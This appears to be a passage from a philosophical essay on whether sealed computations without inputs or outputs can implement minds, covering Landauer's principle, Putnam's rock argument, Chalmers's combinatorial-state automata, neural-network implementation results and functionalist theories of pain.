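A running program is a physical process, so it has physical effects even if a program that does nothing may replace it. Suppose a processor draws 30 watts, performs three billion additions a second, and runs the loop as written. The loop will take a third of a second and turn about 10 joules of electrical energy into heat, whether or not anything uses the total.

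Most of that heat comes from the way people build processors, and better ones produce less. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that one part of the cost has a lower limit. Suppose that a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures the number of possibilities, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. At temperature T, the minimum is

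Q = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin (about 27 °C), this minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) explains more generally that going from n to m equally likely states releases at least kT ln(n/m) of heat. The imagined processor uses about 10⁻⁸ joules for each addition, over three trillion times the minimum for erasing one bit.

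Physicists argued about Landauer's principle for decades. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) reports that experiments with colloidal particles, optically trapped particles and nanomagnetic bits have since confirmed it, with the measured heat approaching kT ln 2 as the experimenters erased more slowly. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes an experiment in which the spin direction of a magnetic molecule with eight iron atoms stored the bit. Nobody can quite reach the limit in practice, because that would take almost unlimited time. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) is about reducing the extra heat that faster erasure produces. Some objections remain. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) lists among them the claim that all data processing dissipates at least kT ln 2, whether or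 not it erases anything, and the opposing claim that even erasure could in principle dissipate no heat.

If Landauer was right about erasure, a computation that erases nothing does not have to release any minimum amount of heat. Turing's wheel with its lever welded in the off position is an example. Each position has exactly one predecessor, so an observer who finds the wheel at q3 knows it came from q2. An AND gate does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0 volts. An adder that replaces 2 and 3 with 5 also loses information, since 5 could have come from 1 and 4. But if the adder keeps one of the original numbers and turns (2, 3) into (2, 5), subtracting 2 from 5 recovers the 3.

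Landauer expected that most real computations would need many irreversible steps. In 1973, his colleague Charles Bennett showed how to convert any Turing machine into a reversible one that computes the same function. The converted machine first runs the original program, recording on a spare tape whatever it needs to undo each step. It then copies the answer onto a blank part of the tape. Finally, it works backwards through the record, undoing each step and clearing its entry, until only the input and the copied answer are left. Erasing the record instead would release a minimum amount of heat for every bit, but undoing the steps has no such minimum.

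A sealed computation doesn't need to copy out its answer before reversing, because nobody wants the answer. An ideal reversible machine could run a billion additions forwards and then backwards, ending in exactly the state in which it started, keeping no record and releasing arbitrarily little heat. This is the closest that physics comes to a computation with no effects. The additions still took place, and anyone who stopped the machine halfway through the forward run would have found half of them done. Similarly, a swimmer who does two lengths of a pool has still swum them, despite finishing at the starting point. A machine can undo simulated suffering only if the simulated suffering took place, though whether undoing it matters morally is a separate question.

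### What time and power give away

Landauer's bound on the heat a machine must release depends on how many possibilities the machine eliminates, not on what they represented. The minimum heat from resetting a million random bits is the same whether they came from a simulated brain or a payroll program. A thermometer on the outside of a computer might therefore show that it is running, but not which program.

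But more detailed measurements can reveal a lot. The primality tester prints 0 for both 91 and 97, but it makes six divisions for the first and eight for the second, so someone with a precise enough stopwatch could tell which of the two it had received. Attackers can use timing in the same way on a lock that checks a four-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first mistake. A slightly slower refusal means another digit was right, so an attacker needs at most 40 guesses instead of up to 10,000.

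Power consumption can leak secrets in a similar way. Some encryption methods raise a number to a secret exponent. A common procedure goes through the exponent's binary digits, squaring the current result for every digit and doing an extra multiplication when the digit is 1. The extra multiplications can be visible on a graph of the device's power use, and someone who sees where they fall can read off the exponent.

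One defence against timing attacks is to make the program do useless work. The primality tester could keep dividing after it had found a divisor, so that both numbers took eight divisions. But a compiler may delete divisions whose results nobody uses. In *Compiler optimization side channel*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, John mentions this problem and also that programs leave sensitive values in the processor's registers. John proposes a more expressive programming language, in which programmers could specify that apparently dead code has to stay.

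Leaks make it harder to say what "sealed" means. The brain simulation in its shielded box could run on a battery, but it would still give off heat, at a rate that may vary slightly with what the simulated brain is doing. If every physical trace counts as an output, hardly any real machine is sealed, and the argument against sealed minds applies to almost nothing. A defender of the argument could count only traces that a specified instrument can detect. But then thicker insulation could turn a process that has outputs into one that has none, and it is hard to believe that insulation could remove a mind or make its suffering stop mattering. Or the defender could count only outputs that the builders intended, but then the existence of a mind would depend on its builders' intentions.

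### Deleting a program and denying that it ran

The billion additions happen when somebody runs the loop unoptimised, but not when a compiler deletes them. The as-if rule allows both, and it would also allow a compiler to insert a billion useless additions into a program that had none. Similarly, a delivery contract may specify the address and the date but leave the route to the driver, and a passenger can still get sick if the driver takes a winding road.

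A computationalist can accept all of this. A compiler that deletes a brain simulation before it runs prevents a mind from existing, because nothing carries out the computation. The simulation and the empty program that replaces it are equivalent by the compiler's standard, but only the simulation would have contained a mind. Someone who argues that neither would have needs a reason to think that this standard is the right one for minds, beyond the fact that compilers use it.

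John Regehr, a compiler researcher, came close to this issue in a blog post, *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* He assumes that a simulation could contain self-aware beings, and asks whether they could notice that a compiler had optimised it. He answers that they could not, because a correct compiler doesn't affect the computation. He then considers more aggressive shortcuts, including simulations that skip steps, and decides that something must be wrong with the whole idea. The fourth of the six possible faults he lists is that we lack languages and compilers that treat self-awareness as a legitimate side effect, which optimisation must not remove.

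Regehr says he doesn't believe any of the first five remarks. He prefers the sixth, that every system mathematics can describe already exists, so running a simulation makes no difference to the beings in it. Still, the fourth remark accurately describes existing compilers. The C++ list includes files and interactive devices but not self-awareness, so a compiler that deleted a self-aware program with no output would be working correctly.

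That is a problem for Regehr's first answer. He notes that an optimisation is usually called "correct" if it preserves a program's externally visible behaviour. By that definition, deleting a silent simulation is also correct. The simulated beings would not notice, but only because they would not exist. So even if nobody inside could detect an optimisation, it might still change their experience.

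The remark also doesn't show that self-awareness is unreal or has no physical basis. The list of observable behaviours reflects what people want from compiled programs, and the C++ draft explicitly lets compilers guarantee more than the minimum. Crude tools for preserving a process already exist. A programmer worried about a simulated brain could mark all its variables as volatile or turn optimisation off. In practice, a large simulation might survive without either precaution because, as Gwyn pointed out, it is generally too hard for a compiler to establish how much of a program has no observable effect. But no compiler can recognise which processes are self-aware, and a programmer deciding which variables to mark would have the same problem.

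## Why any object can be said to run an automaton without input

A programmer who wants to protect a simulated mind from a compiler assumes that some physical processes carry out a given computation and others don't. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that this is wrong for automata without input, because every ordinary object carries out all of them. If he is right, and running some automaton without input is enough for a mind, then a rock has a mind. Putnam took this as a reason to give up computationalism, which Bishop and Nasuto judge he had done more than any other philosopher to establish. Searle reached a similar conclusion about a wall with a less detailed argument.

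### A rock that runs ABABABA

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's proof step by step. The proof relies on the physical principle that an ordinary object is never twice in exactly the same total state, meaning its physical makeup specified in perfect detail. Putnam argues that the principle holds because radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every ordinary object and keep changing it. Chalmers notes that influences from several sources might cancel out and return an object to an earlier state, but the theorem would still cover every object that never repeats a total state.

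The proof is about finite-state automata, which have a limited number of states. It goes as follows:

1. Choose an automaton. Putnam's has two states, A and B, and always passes from one to the other. If it starts at A, its first seven states are ABABABA.
2. Choose an object and a period, such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and divide the period into seven one-minute intervals.
3. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and call the collection s1. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s7. Since the rock never repeats a total state, no total state belongs to two collections.
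4. Let *a* be the condition of being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let *b* be the condition of being in s2, s4 or s6.
5. Let *a* stand for A, and *b* for B.

Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock alternates between *a* and *b*, starting in *a*, which is the run ABABABA. The same method works for any other automaton without input. One works out the automaton's run from its table and groups the rock's minutes to match.

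Some people reject the proof because conditions like "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" look artificial. Chalmers doesn't, because he knows of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would rule out such conditions, and the distinction would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. Another objection is that the states *a* and *b* change with time. Chalmers thinks this misreads the proof, which uses times only to pick out total states. In principle, the same total states could be listed without mentioning times.

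*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) replaces the rock with a digital counter and the automaton with Turing's wheel. The counter shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. The lower two rows of the table show which wheel position each number stands for, one row for a lever that stays off and the next for a lever that is on only for the first tick.

| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
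|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever off throughout | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lever on for one tick, then off | q1 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | q2 |

The counter does the same thing in both cases, and only the labels differ. A rock could replace the counter, since any series of states that doesn't repeat will do. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still lists Putnam's argument among the objections to computationalism. It adds that someone who knew the mapping could in principle connect a monitor to the rock and display the right picture.

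### Who does the computing?

Manheim points out in a forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, that a list of whole numbers would serve as well as the counter or the rock. Step N of any computation can correspond to the number N, yet nobody thinks that numbers compute. To write down the correspondences, someone has to carry out the computation somewhere else to find out what it does at each step. A real computer is different because the rules for reading its voltages as digits are short and can be written before anyone knows the result.

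One commenter objects that a brain computes even if nobody has written down which brain states correspond to which computational states, and asks why a bag of popcorn should be different. This is a fair reply to the claim that the computing happens wherever somebody constructs the mapping. But Manheim's point doesn't depend on that claim, because a mapping can be long or short whether or not anyone has written it. Another commenter proposes measuring this by comparing two programs. The first is the shortest program that prints a complete record of one second of brain activity, and the second is the shortest that prints the same record when it can also use a record of a sandstorm. If the sandstorm were doing what the brain does, the second program should be far shorter. It probably wouldn't be, so the sandstorm contributes almost nothing. The commenter worries that the test depends on recording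 brains and sandstorms in a format that people find natural. Wolpert and Korbel suggested a similar remedy, which was to limit how hard a mapping may be to calculate.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers locates the mistake elsewhere, in the step from *a* to *b*. Putnam's proof shows only that whenever the rock spent one of those seven minutes in *a*, it spent the next minute, if there was one, in *b*. Chalmers's counterfactual condition requires that the rock would go on to *b* however it came to be in *a*. In the same way, any two bodies with mass attract each other, not only those that happen to do so between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

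The rock fails this requirement because its behaviour depends on its surroundings. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled slightly and entered total states that belong to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam tried to show that being in *a* determines the rock's next state by imagining a being with unlimited mathematical ability who calculates what the rock will do. But this being would also need to know the state of the surroundings over the next minute. Chalmers regards that as cheating, because specifying all future disturbances in advance rules out any that could make the transition fail.

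The rock also fails to implement an automaton that has states the run never reaches. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, with rules that lead from C to D and from D to A. A run that starts at A never visits C or D, so Putnam's method doesn't assign any physical condition to them, and there is no fact about what the rock would do if it were in C. Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with observing that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton. A system must go through *ababab* to implement the two-state automaton, but doing so isn't sufficient.

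States that a run never visits can still serve a purpose, because an automaton's table often covers several starting states, and most useful machines visit only a few of their states on any one occasion. A calculator adding 2 and 3, for example, would have given 15 if the numbers had been 7 and 8.

Putnam had already considered one objection of this kind, that the rock might have gone to *b* even if it had not been in *a*. He answered that such claims depend on which imaginary situations are most similar to the actual one, and that such similarity is even vaguer than the idea of implementation it is supposed to clarify. Chalmers replies that his condition doesn't involve similarity, because it covers every situation, or nearly every situation, in which the system is in *a*.

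### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows how to get around his own objections. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that can be in any of many positions and stays where it is put. Clocks are common, and radioactive decay might provide some natural ones. A scratch on a rock can serve as a dial, with its possible lengths as the positions.

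An object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input. The table shows this for a four-state automaton with the rules A→B, B→A, C→D and D→A. Each entry is the automaton state that a combination of clock reading and dial position represents.

| Clock reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B | A | B |

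The dial is actually at 1, so the top row shows what happens. The bottom row shows what would have happened if the dial had been at 2, and it supplies physical conditions for C and D. A group of combinations from both rows now stands for state A, and every combination in the group leads to one that stands for B. The rules for B, C and D hold as well. If the automaton had further states that neither row reached, a third dial position could start from one of them, and so on until none were left. The only difficulty is that the last clock reading has no successor. Chalmers avoids this by supposing that the clock never runs out of new states, which he thinks is true of some part of most continuous systems.

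This construction fully meets the counterfactual condition. Its transitions don't depend on the weather, and it includes states that never come up. So the condition alone does not rule out that rocks implement automata without input, although *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* calls it a natural reply to Putnam.

Chalmers concludes that these automata have too little structure to describe a mind. Each state has exactly one successor, so an automaton with *n* states must return to an earlier state within *n* steps, and from then on it repeats itself. Its states therefore form paths that lead into loops, and some of the paths may join. Turing's wheel with its lever welded in the off position is a single loop of three states. A clock can imitate movement along any path and a dial can imitate the choice of which path to start on, so an object with both can imitate the whole automaton.

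This applies to complicated processes too, if we treat each total state as a single unit. A Game of Life board with 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns. If we name each pattern and ignore its contents, the board becomes a set of paths and loops, which a clock and a dial with enough positions would implement. The same is true of a digital brain simulation in a sealed box. Under this description, a suitable rock carries out everything the simulation does. This is the best support Putnam's theorem gives for inferring "computes nothing in particular" from "no input or output".

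Input lets an automaton take different paths. With a working lever, the wheel can either stay at q1 or go on to q2, and there are 64 possible sequences of lever settings over six seconds. Chalmers argues that a description of a person must include such branching, since people would have acted differently in different circumstances. A videotape of someone's life shows the same events in the same order, but it can go only one way. Chalmers extends the point to people who can neither sense nor move by counting stimulation of the brain's sensory areas as the input.

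### Right behaviour and a list of inputs

Putnam limited his claim about rocks to automata without input or output. A rock has no lever for input or lamp for output, and he accepted that inputs and outputs, unlike internal states, can't be assigned at will. But he argued that any object with the right relation between inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. We can label its internal states as before, choosing labels to fit the inputs that arrive. If anything with the right behaviour also has the internal states that functionalists had added to behaviourism, then functionalism, as Putnam put it, "would imply behaviorism". Bishop and Nasuto still quoted this line against computationalism in 2026.

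In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz goes further than Putnam by treating an object's boundary as its input. The state of a wall's surface never repeats, so one can label its state in the first time interval as the automaton's first input, its state in the second interval as the second input, and so on. The wall's interior supplies the automaton's internal states. The same labeling works for any automaton and any series of inputs.

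Both constructions fail for a machine that responds to input, such as the wheel. In the seven-second run described earlier, the wheel went through q1 q2 q3 q3 q3 q1 q2. An ordinary clock can match this run if seconds 1 and 6 stand for q1, seconds 2 and 7 for q2, and seconds 3 to 5 for q3. But if somebody had turned the lever on in second 1, the wheel would have stayed at q1, whereas the clock would have gone on to second 2, which stands for q2. Chalmers makes the general objection to Putnam that an object whose internal states follow a fixed order can't respond to input, so it can't implement a machine that does.

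Scheutz doubts that we can require a system to respond correctly to inputs that don't occur. A personal computer would stop working properly near a strong magnet, but this is not a serious problem, because Chalmers allows an exception for extraordinary circumstances. Scheutz's labels also cover only one series of inputs, so there is no answer to what the wall would have done with another. This is a defect in the case for calling the wall a wheel, because the labels leave out two of the six entries in the wheel's table. Scheutz concludes only that nobody yet had an adequate theory of implementation, not that Searle was right about walls.

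Once again, Chalmers finds a way to rescue most of Putnam's result. An object that keeps a record of all its inputs is in a different state after every different series of inputs, and each of these states can have its own label. For the wheel, starting at q1, the labels begin like this:

| Record of lever settings | Stands for |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | q1 |
| off | q2 |
| on | q1 |
| off, off | q3 |
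| off, on | q2 |
| on, off | q2 |
| on, on | q1 |

If a record stands for q2, adding the setting "off" produces a longer record that stands for q3, and adding "on" produces one that stands for q2. All six of the wheel's rules hold in this way for every series of settings, not just the actual one. A notebook that lists lever settings therefore has the internal states of Turing's wheel, and a device that contains such a notebook and lights its lamp at the right times implements the wheel. If an automaton has states it can't reach from its starting state, a dial accounts for them as before.

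So any object with an input record and a dial implements every automaton that shares its outward behaviour. The machine that only prints 0 implements the primality tester once someone attaches a dial and a list of the numbers it has received. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but says we seem to have to accept it for automata of this kind. It would also mean that any two people with the same dispositions to behave would have the same mental states if each carried a video camera and a dial. Even a giant table listing an answer to every possible series of inputs might be as conscious as a person.

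A rule that counts only what affects the machine's printed output would exclude the notebook, but it would also exclude the primality tester's calculations, which were supposed to be genuine. Chalmers mentions this difficulty and leaves open whether a suitable condition of causal relevance exists. Anyone who uses such a condition against sealed computations faces the same difficulty, since it could easily exclude, along with the fakes, genuine calculations that don't affect the output.

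Chalmers describes another route from functionalism to behaviourism, which doesn't require clocks or notebooks. By a textbook theorem, all finite-state automata with the same input-output relation implement a common simpler automaton that also has this relation. For example, the primality tester and the machine that only prints 0 both implement an automaton with a single state that answers 0 to everything. Suppose that whenever a simpler automaton is enough to produce a system's behaviour, the system's mental properties come from that automaton, and any extra structure is a detail of how the system is built. Then two systems that behave alike must have the same mental properties. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to reject either the supposition or the idea that finite-state automata are the right description of a mind, and Chalmers rejects the latter.

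### States made of parts

The trouble with a finite-state automaton, according to Chalmers, is that each state is a bare label with nothing inside it. A brain's state consists of the states of billions of neurons, which affect one another in particular ways. To represent this, he introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA. Its state is a list of components,

[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ],

each of which can take a limited number of values. The components are comparable to the squares of a Turing machine's tape or the cells in the Game of Life. For each component, a rule determines the next value from the previous values of all the components, or often of just a few nearby ones, together with any input. Outputs can have rules of the same kind.

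A physical system implements a CSA when three conditions hold. First, the system divides into parts, one for each component, each in its own region of space. Second, the physical states of each part correspond to the values of its component. Third, for every possible combination of values and inputs, putting the parts in the corresponding states and giving them the corresponding inputs would cause them to enter the states that the rules require and produce any required output.

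Here is a small example with no input or output. Three cells stand in a row, and each holds 0 or 1. Every second, the left cell takes the middle cell's old value, and the middle cell takes the right cell's old value. The right cell becomes 1 if the left and middle cells had different values, and 0 if they had the same value. Starting from 001, the cells go through seven patterns and then begin again:

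001 → 010 → 101 → 011 → 111 → 110 → 100 → 001

The pattern 000 stays as it is. As a finite-state automaton, the system is a loop of seven states and one state that leads to itself, so a clock and a dial implement it. Implementing the system as a CSA requires much more. If the cells are at 001 and somebody changes only the left cell to 1, the pattern becomes 101, and the next one must be 011 instead of 010. Changing the left cell must therefore change the right cell a second later and leave the middle cell's next value alone. Changing any cell in any pattern must likewise lead to the correct next pattern. A wristwatch doesn't have three parts that depend on one another in this way, and renaming the positions of its hands doesn't create them.

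Renaming fails because each cell must correspond to a separate region. Without this requirement, one could let "left cell at 1" mean that the whole watch is in one of the four states labelled 101, 111, 110 or 100, and define the other cells similarly. The watch would then have a left, middle and right cell in name, but nobody could change one independently of the others. Chalmers shows that if such definitions were allowed, implementing a CSA would be no harder than implementing the corresponding finite-state automaton.

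### How large a fake would have to be

The notebook trick can't be extended to a CSA just by giving each part of an object its own notebook to record the inputs. Suppose an object has three parts, with the records *a*, *b* and *c*, and an input I arrives. If each part adds the input to its own record, the new records are *a*I, *b*I and *c*I. The first part's new state then depends only on *a* and I, whereas the rules of a CSA usually make it depend on *b* and *c* too. In the row of cells, for example, the right cell's next value depends entirely on the other two.

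So each part has to copy the records of all the parts. After one step, all three contain *abc*I. Each combination of old states then leaves its own mark on each part, and one can choose labels that satisfy every rule. But the records become at least three times as long with every step. After 100 steps they have grown by a factor of

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷.

For *n* parts, the factor is *n* at each step. With a billion parts, nine steps give a factor of 10⁸¹, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chalmers calculates that a fake implementation of a CSA complex enough for a mind would reach the limits of the universe in the number of steps a brain takes in a fraction of a second. He concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex CSA does so because its parts really affect one another in the right ways.

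None of this requires the CSA to have inputs or outputs. The records triple in length even if no input arrives, and the three cells have a definite set of dependencies although nothing enters or leaves them. Chalmers says that a CSA without inputs and outputs escapes Putnam's objection, and he offers such a CSA as another way to describe people who can neither sense nor move. If he is right, the first premise of the argument against sealed minds is false. What a process computes depends on how its parts affect one another, and they can do so without inputs or outputs, as in a sealed simulated brain. A finite-state automaton gets its branching from input, but a sealed CSA still branches because each part receives the states of the others and would have gone on differently if those states had been different.

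Brown (2012), however, suggests in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* that finite CSAs without input have trivial implementations, very like those that Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. A sealed box would implement this kind of CSA, so the suggestion matters more here than for ordinary computers. Chalmers's calculation counts against it to some extent, since the calculation applies with or without input. But Chalmers assumes that a fake works by blindly recording everything, and another kind of fake might not have to grow.

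Brown also argues that CSAs are too powerful to count as a model of computation in the usual sense, because they can perform any computation in a single step. A rule may be any function of the previous state, so a CSA could have a component that determines whether a number is prime in one step, without doing any division. A computationalist who thinks the steps matter must therefore say that a mind depends on a CSA whose rules are as simple and local as the interactions between neurons.

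### The flaws that Chalmers admits

Chalmers concedes that his definition still counts the astronomically large fakes as implementations. They can't exist in this universe, but he thinks they shouldn't count even in an imaginary one, because they lack the right kind of causal structure. This matters most if the right computation must produce a mind as a matter of logic, because the fakes would then have minds too. If it produces a mind only because of the laws of nature, a merely imaginable fake proves nothing. Chalmers considers requiring that a single uniform mechanism underlie each transition, instead of the long list of unrelated cases on which a fake depends. But he doesn't see how to state this requirement precisely, and he leaves it as a challenge.

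The requirement of separate regions may also exclude too much. Many computers move data while they run and use pointers to track where each item is. A variable's value may be in one region and then in another a second later, yet the computer is surely carrying out its program. Chalmers suggests that the computer implements a more complicated CSA in the strict sense, and that a purely mathematical relation connects this CSA to the simpler one the programmer had in mind. But some condition of independence has to remain, or CSAs reduce to finite-state automata.

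He accepts that one object can implement many CSAs. Everything implements a CSA with a single state, and a powerful computer that runs two programs of the right kind at once might have two minds. So people can choose how to describe an object, but each description is still either true or false of it, and a complex description is true of very few objects.

### Neural networks that implement every algorithm

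Research on artificial neural networks has made the question about separate regions more pressing. These networks consist of layers of simple units, each holding a number that depends on the numbers in the previous layer. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes an attempt to find this algorithm in a network that had learned the task. The researchers couldn't find separate groups of units for the two pairs. They did find the algorithm after rotating the layer mathematically, which means treating certain weighted mixtures of the units as the variables. The network doesn't implement the algorithm if separate regions are strictly required. But if mixtures are acceptable,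 it is hard to say which ones.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, investigated what happens if any mixture is acceptable, however complicated, as long as it loses no information. They proved that a neural network then implements every algorithm for the task it performs, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be arranged in a numbered list, as texts can;
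- no layer loses any information about the input;
- every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output;
- the network is large enough, and suitably ordered, for the algorithm's steps to fit into it;
- the network already performs the task correctly.

The conditions for implementation in this theorem are causal, since they concern what the network does when somebody interferes with it and not just the order of its states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* therefore treats the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument that plausibly affects every causal account philosophers have proposed, including Chalmers's. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to CSAs as Chalmers defined them, because he required each component to occupy its own region, and a complicated mixture of units doesn't. The theorem is a problem for anyone who relaxes that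 requirement, as Chalmers himself thought might be necessary, without limiting how far.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such mixtures can be found in practice. They ran a network on one input, replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. On the matching task, the most complicated mixtures they tried gave correct predictions more than 80% of the time, even for untrained networks with random connections.

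The result was more extreme for language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm chooses the answer by checking the order in which the names recur. The models had between 31 million and 410 million adjustable numbers. Before any training, none of them could do the task, yet the predictions were right 100% of the time. The procedure that found the mixtures had therefore presumably learned the task itself. Manheim similarly says that the rock's computing takes place in the construction of the mapping.

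The method failed for one proposed algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first object and works out the rest in a single step. The predictions were right about half the time, no better than guessing between yes and no, although Sutter and colleagues suspect that a more powerful mapping would have succeeded. A mapping for the language task also did badly when they tested it on new names. They describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the known cases so closely that the result is useless for new ones.

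The theorem bears more on Putnam's claim about behaviourism than on sealed boxes. It assumes that the network already gives the right answers, and shows that its internal steps can then be anything. It also tests a network only with internal states that some input would produce. A sealed process with a fixed starting state has just one run, so the only state available to replace any part of it is the one that the part is already in, and every such test would succeed without showing anything. To find out what a sealed process computes, one has to consider what would happen if its parts were in other states, whether or not the process could reach them by itself. Chalmers's definition of a CSA covers these cases.

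*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts even the strangest mappings as implementations, since each would in principle let someone predict and control the network. But it holds that few of them explain anything. A good explanation has to work for new cases, such as when a child who can compare shapes and faces goes on to compare arrows. The mapping that failed on new names would not meet this requirement.

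That is a sensible standard for scientists, who can choose their explanations to suit what they want to predict. A computationalist needs an objective standard, because whether a process contains a mind can't depend on what anyone wants to predict. A limit on how complicated the mapping may be would be objective, and it would apply to systems with or without input and output. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to set the limit.

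## Inputs and outputs in functionalist theories of mind

Functionalists have an older way of limiting which objects can fit a description of a mind. They let the inner states be anything but describe the inputs and outputs in ordinary physical terms, such as damaged skin or a cry. An object must then have the right physical inputs and outputs before anyone labels its inner states. A sealed system has neither, so it seems bound to fail this requirement.

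Whether it fails depends on the version of functionalism. We can compare the versions by supposing that the builders of the sealed box copied the brain of someone with a toothache, and asking whether the copy is in pain. The copy includes the sensory neurons, which now receive no input, and the motor neurons, which are no longer connected to any muscles. The simulated neurons in between affect one another just as the originals did.

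### Putnam's machine tables

Putnam gave functionalism its best-known early form in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, long before he argued that rocks run every automaton without input. The paper proposes that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, not a physical or chemical state of its brain. It models the organism as a probabilistic automaton, with a table that gives the probability of each next state and each motor output for every state and every complete set of sensory inputs. Putnam assumes that the sense organs and motor organs have a physical specification, but only the table specifies the states.

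Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates the difference with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| | State S1 | State S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel goes in | Nothing comes out; go to S2 | A Coke comes out; go to S1 |
| Dime goes in | A Coke comes out; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel come out; go to S1 |

Readers must already know what nickels, dimes and Cokes are, but they need no prior knowledge of S1 and S2, which could be positions of a lever or charges in a circuit. A crude machine functionalist might call S1 the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel. Nobody believes that a drinks machine has desires, but machine functionalists make the same kind of claim about people, using a much larger table.

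Putnam's hypothesis about pain has four clauses:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism fits at least one machine table of a certain kind, which must include something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each fit a table of this kind.
4. For each such table, there is a subset of the sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain when, and only when, it receives an input from that subset.

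The third clause of Putnam's 1967 account of pain prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single organism that feels pain. The first clause is empty, as Putnam admits in parentheses, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. He treats this as a harmless detail.

By the fourth clause, the copy in the box is not in pain, since it receives no sensory input. It may still be capable of pain, because the second clause concerns only which table it fits. But the fourth clause is doubtful even for ordinary people, since some stroke patients have pain caused by brain damage rather than by signals from the body's pain sensors. A machine functionalist can avoid the problem by identifying pain with a state in the table, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory. Then the copy is in pain if it is in the right state, and being in that state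 depends on what it would do if various inputs arrived, even if none ever do.

This version has a different defect. A state in a machine table is the state of the whole system, so a person with a toothache is in a different state when hungry than after eating, and no single entry in the table is the toothache. According to the encyclopedia, this is why most functionalists now define mental states by a method from the philosopher David Lewis.

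### Lewis's detective story

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the method with a story in which a detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. In the detective's account, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard of X, Y or Z, and learn what the names mean only from the roles in the story. If it turns out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things and no other trio did, it follows that X is Plum.

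The story can introduce three new names at once because the guests already understand "attic", "bomb" and "billiard room". Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind, made up of platitudes that everyone knows about how stimuli, mental states and responses cause one another. The names of mental states are its new terms, and the words for stimuli and responses are already understood.

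Block gives a miniature example. Suppose that all anyone knew about pain was the following theory:

*Skin damage causes pain. Pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch". Worry causes a wrinkled brow.*

First, replace the names of the mental states with variables, x for pain and y for worry. Then say that there are states that fit:

*There are states x and y such that skin damage causes x, x causes y and a cry of "ouch", and y causes a wrinkled brow.*

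This is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and it contains no mental words. By this definition, someone is in pain if there are two such states and the person is in the first. Pain and worry each help to define the other, but the definition isn't circular because it introduces both together. As Block notes, it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two suitable states, but no pain, so the real theory would have to be much longer.

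It would also need its words for stimuli and responses. Suppose we replaced those with variables as well:

*There are a, x, y, b and c such that a causes x, x causes y and b, and y causes c.*

Heavy rain causes a flood, the flood causes a road closure and damp cellars, and the road closure makes a bus late. The flood therefore fits the definition of pain. Using mental words for the outputs would not help, because "complains of pain" picks out the right behaviour only for people who already know what pain is.

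Lewis's definition doesn't settle whether the copy has mental states. The copy's toothache still causes worry and a wish for the toothache to stop, so the platitudes that connect mental states with one another hold, but those about teeth and groans don't. Lewis allows a theory to be slightly wrong, and suggests requiring only that most of the platitudes be true. But the mental terms also apply all together or not at all, so a system whose states come nowhere near fitting the theory has no mental states. Lewis adds that a state can occupy the role of a belief or desire only if it has the proper lawful relation to behaviour, a requirement the copy seems to fail.

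### Block's dilemma

Block argues that nobody can describe the inputs and outputs satisfactorily. He calls a theory of mind *chauvinist* if it denies minds to things that have them, and *liberal* if it grants minds to things that don't.

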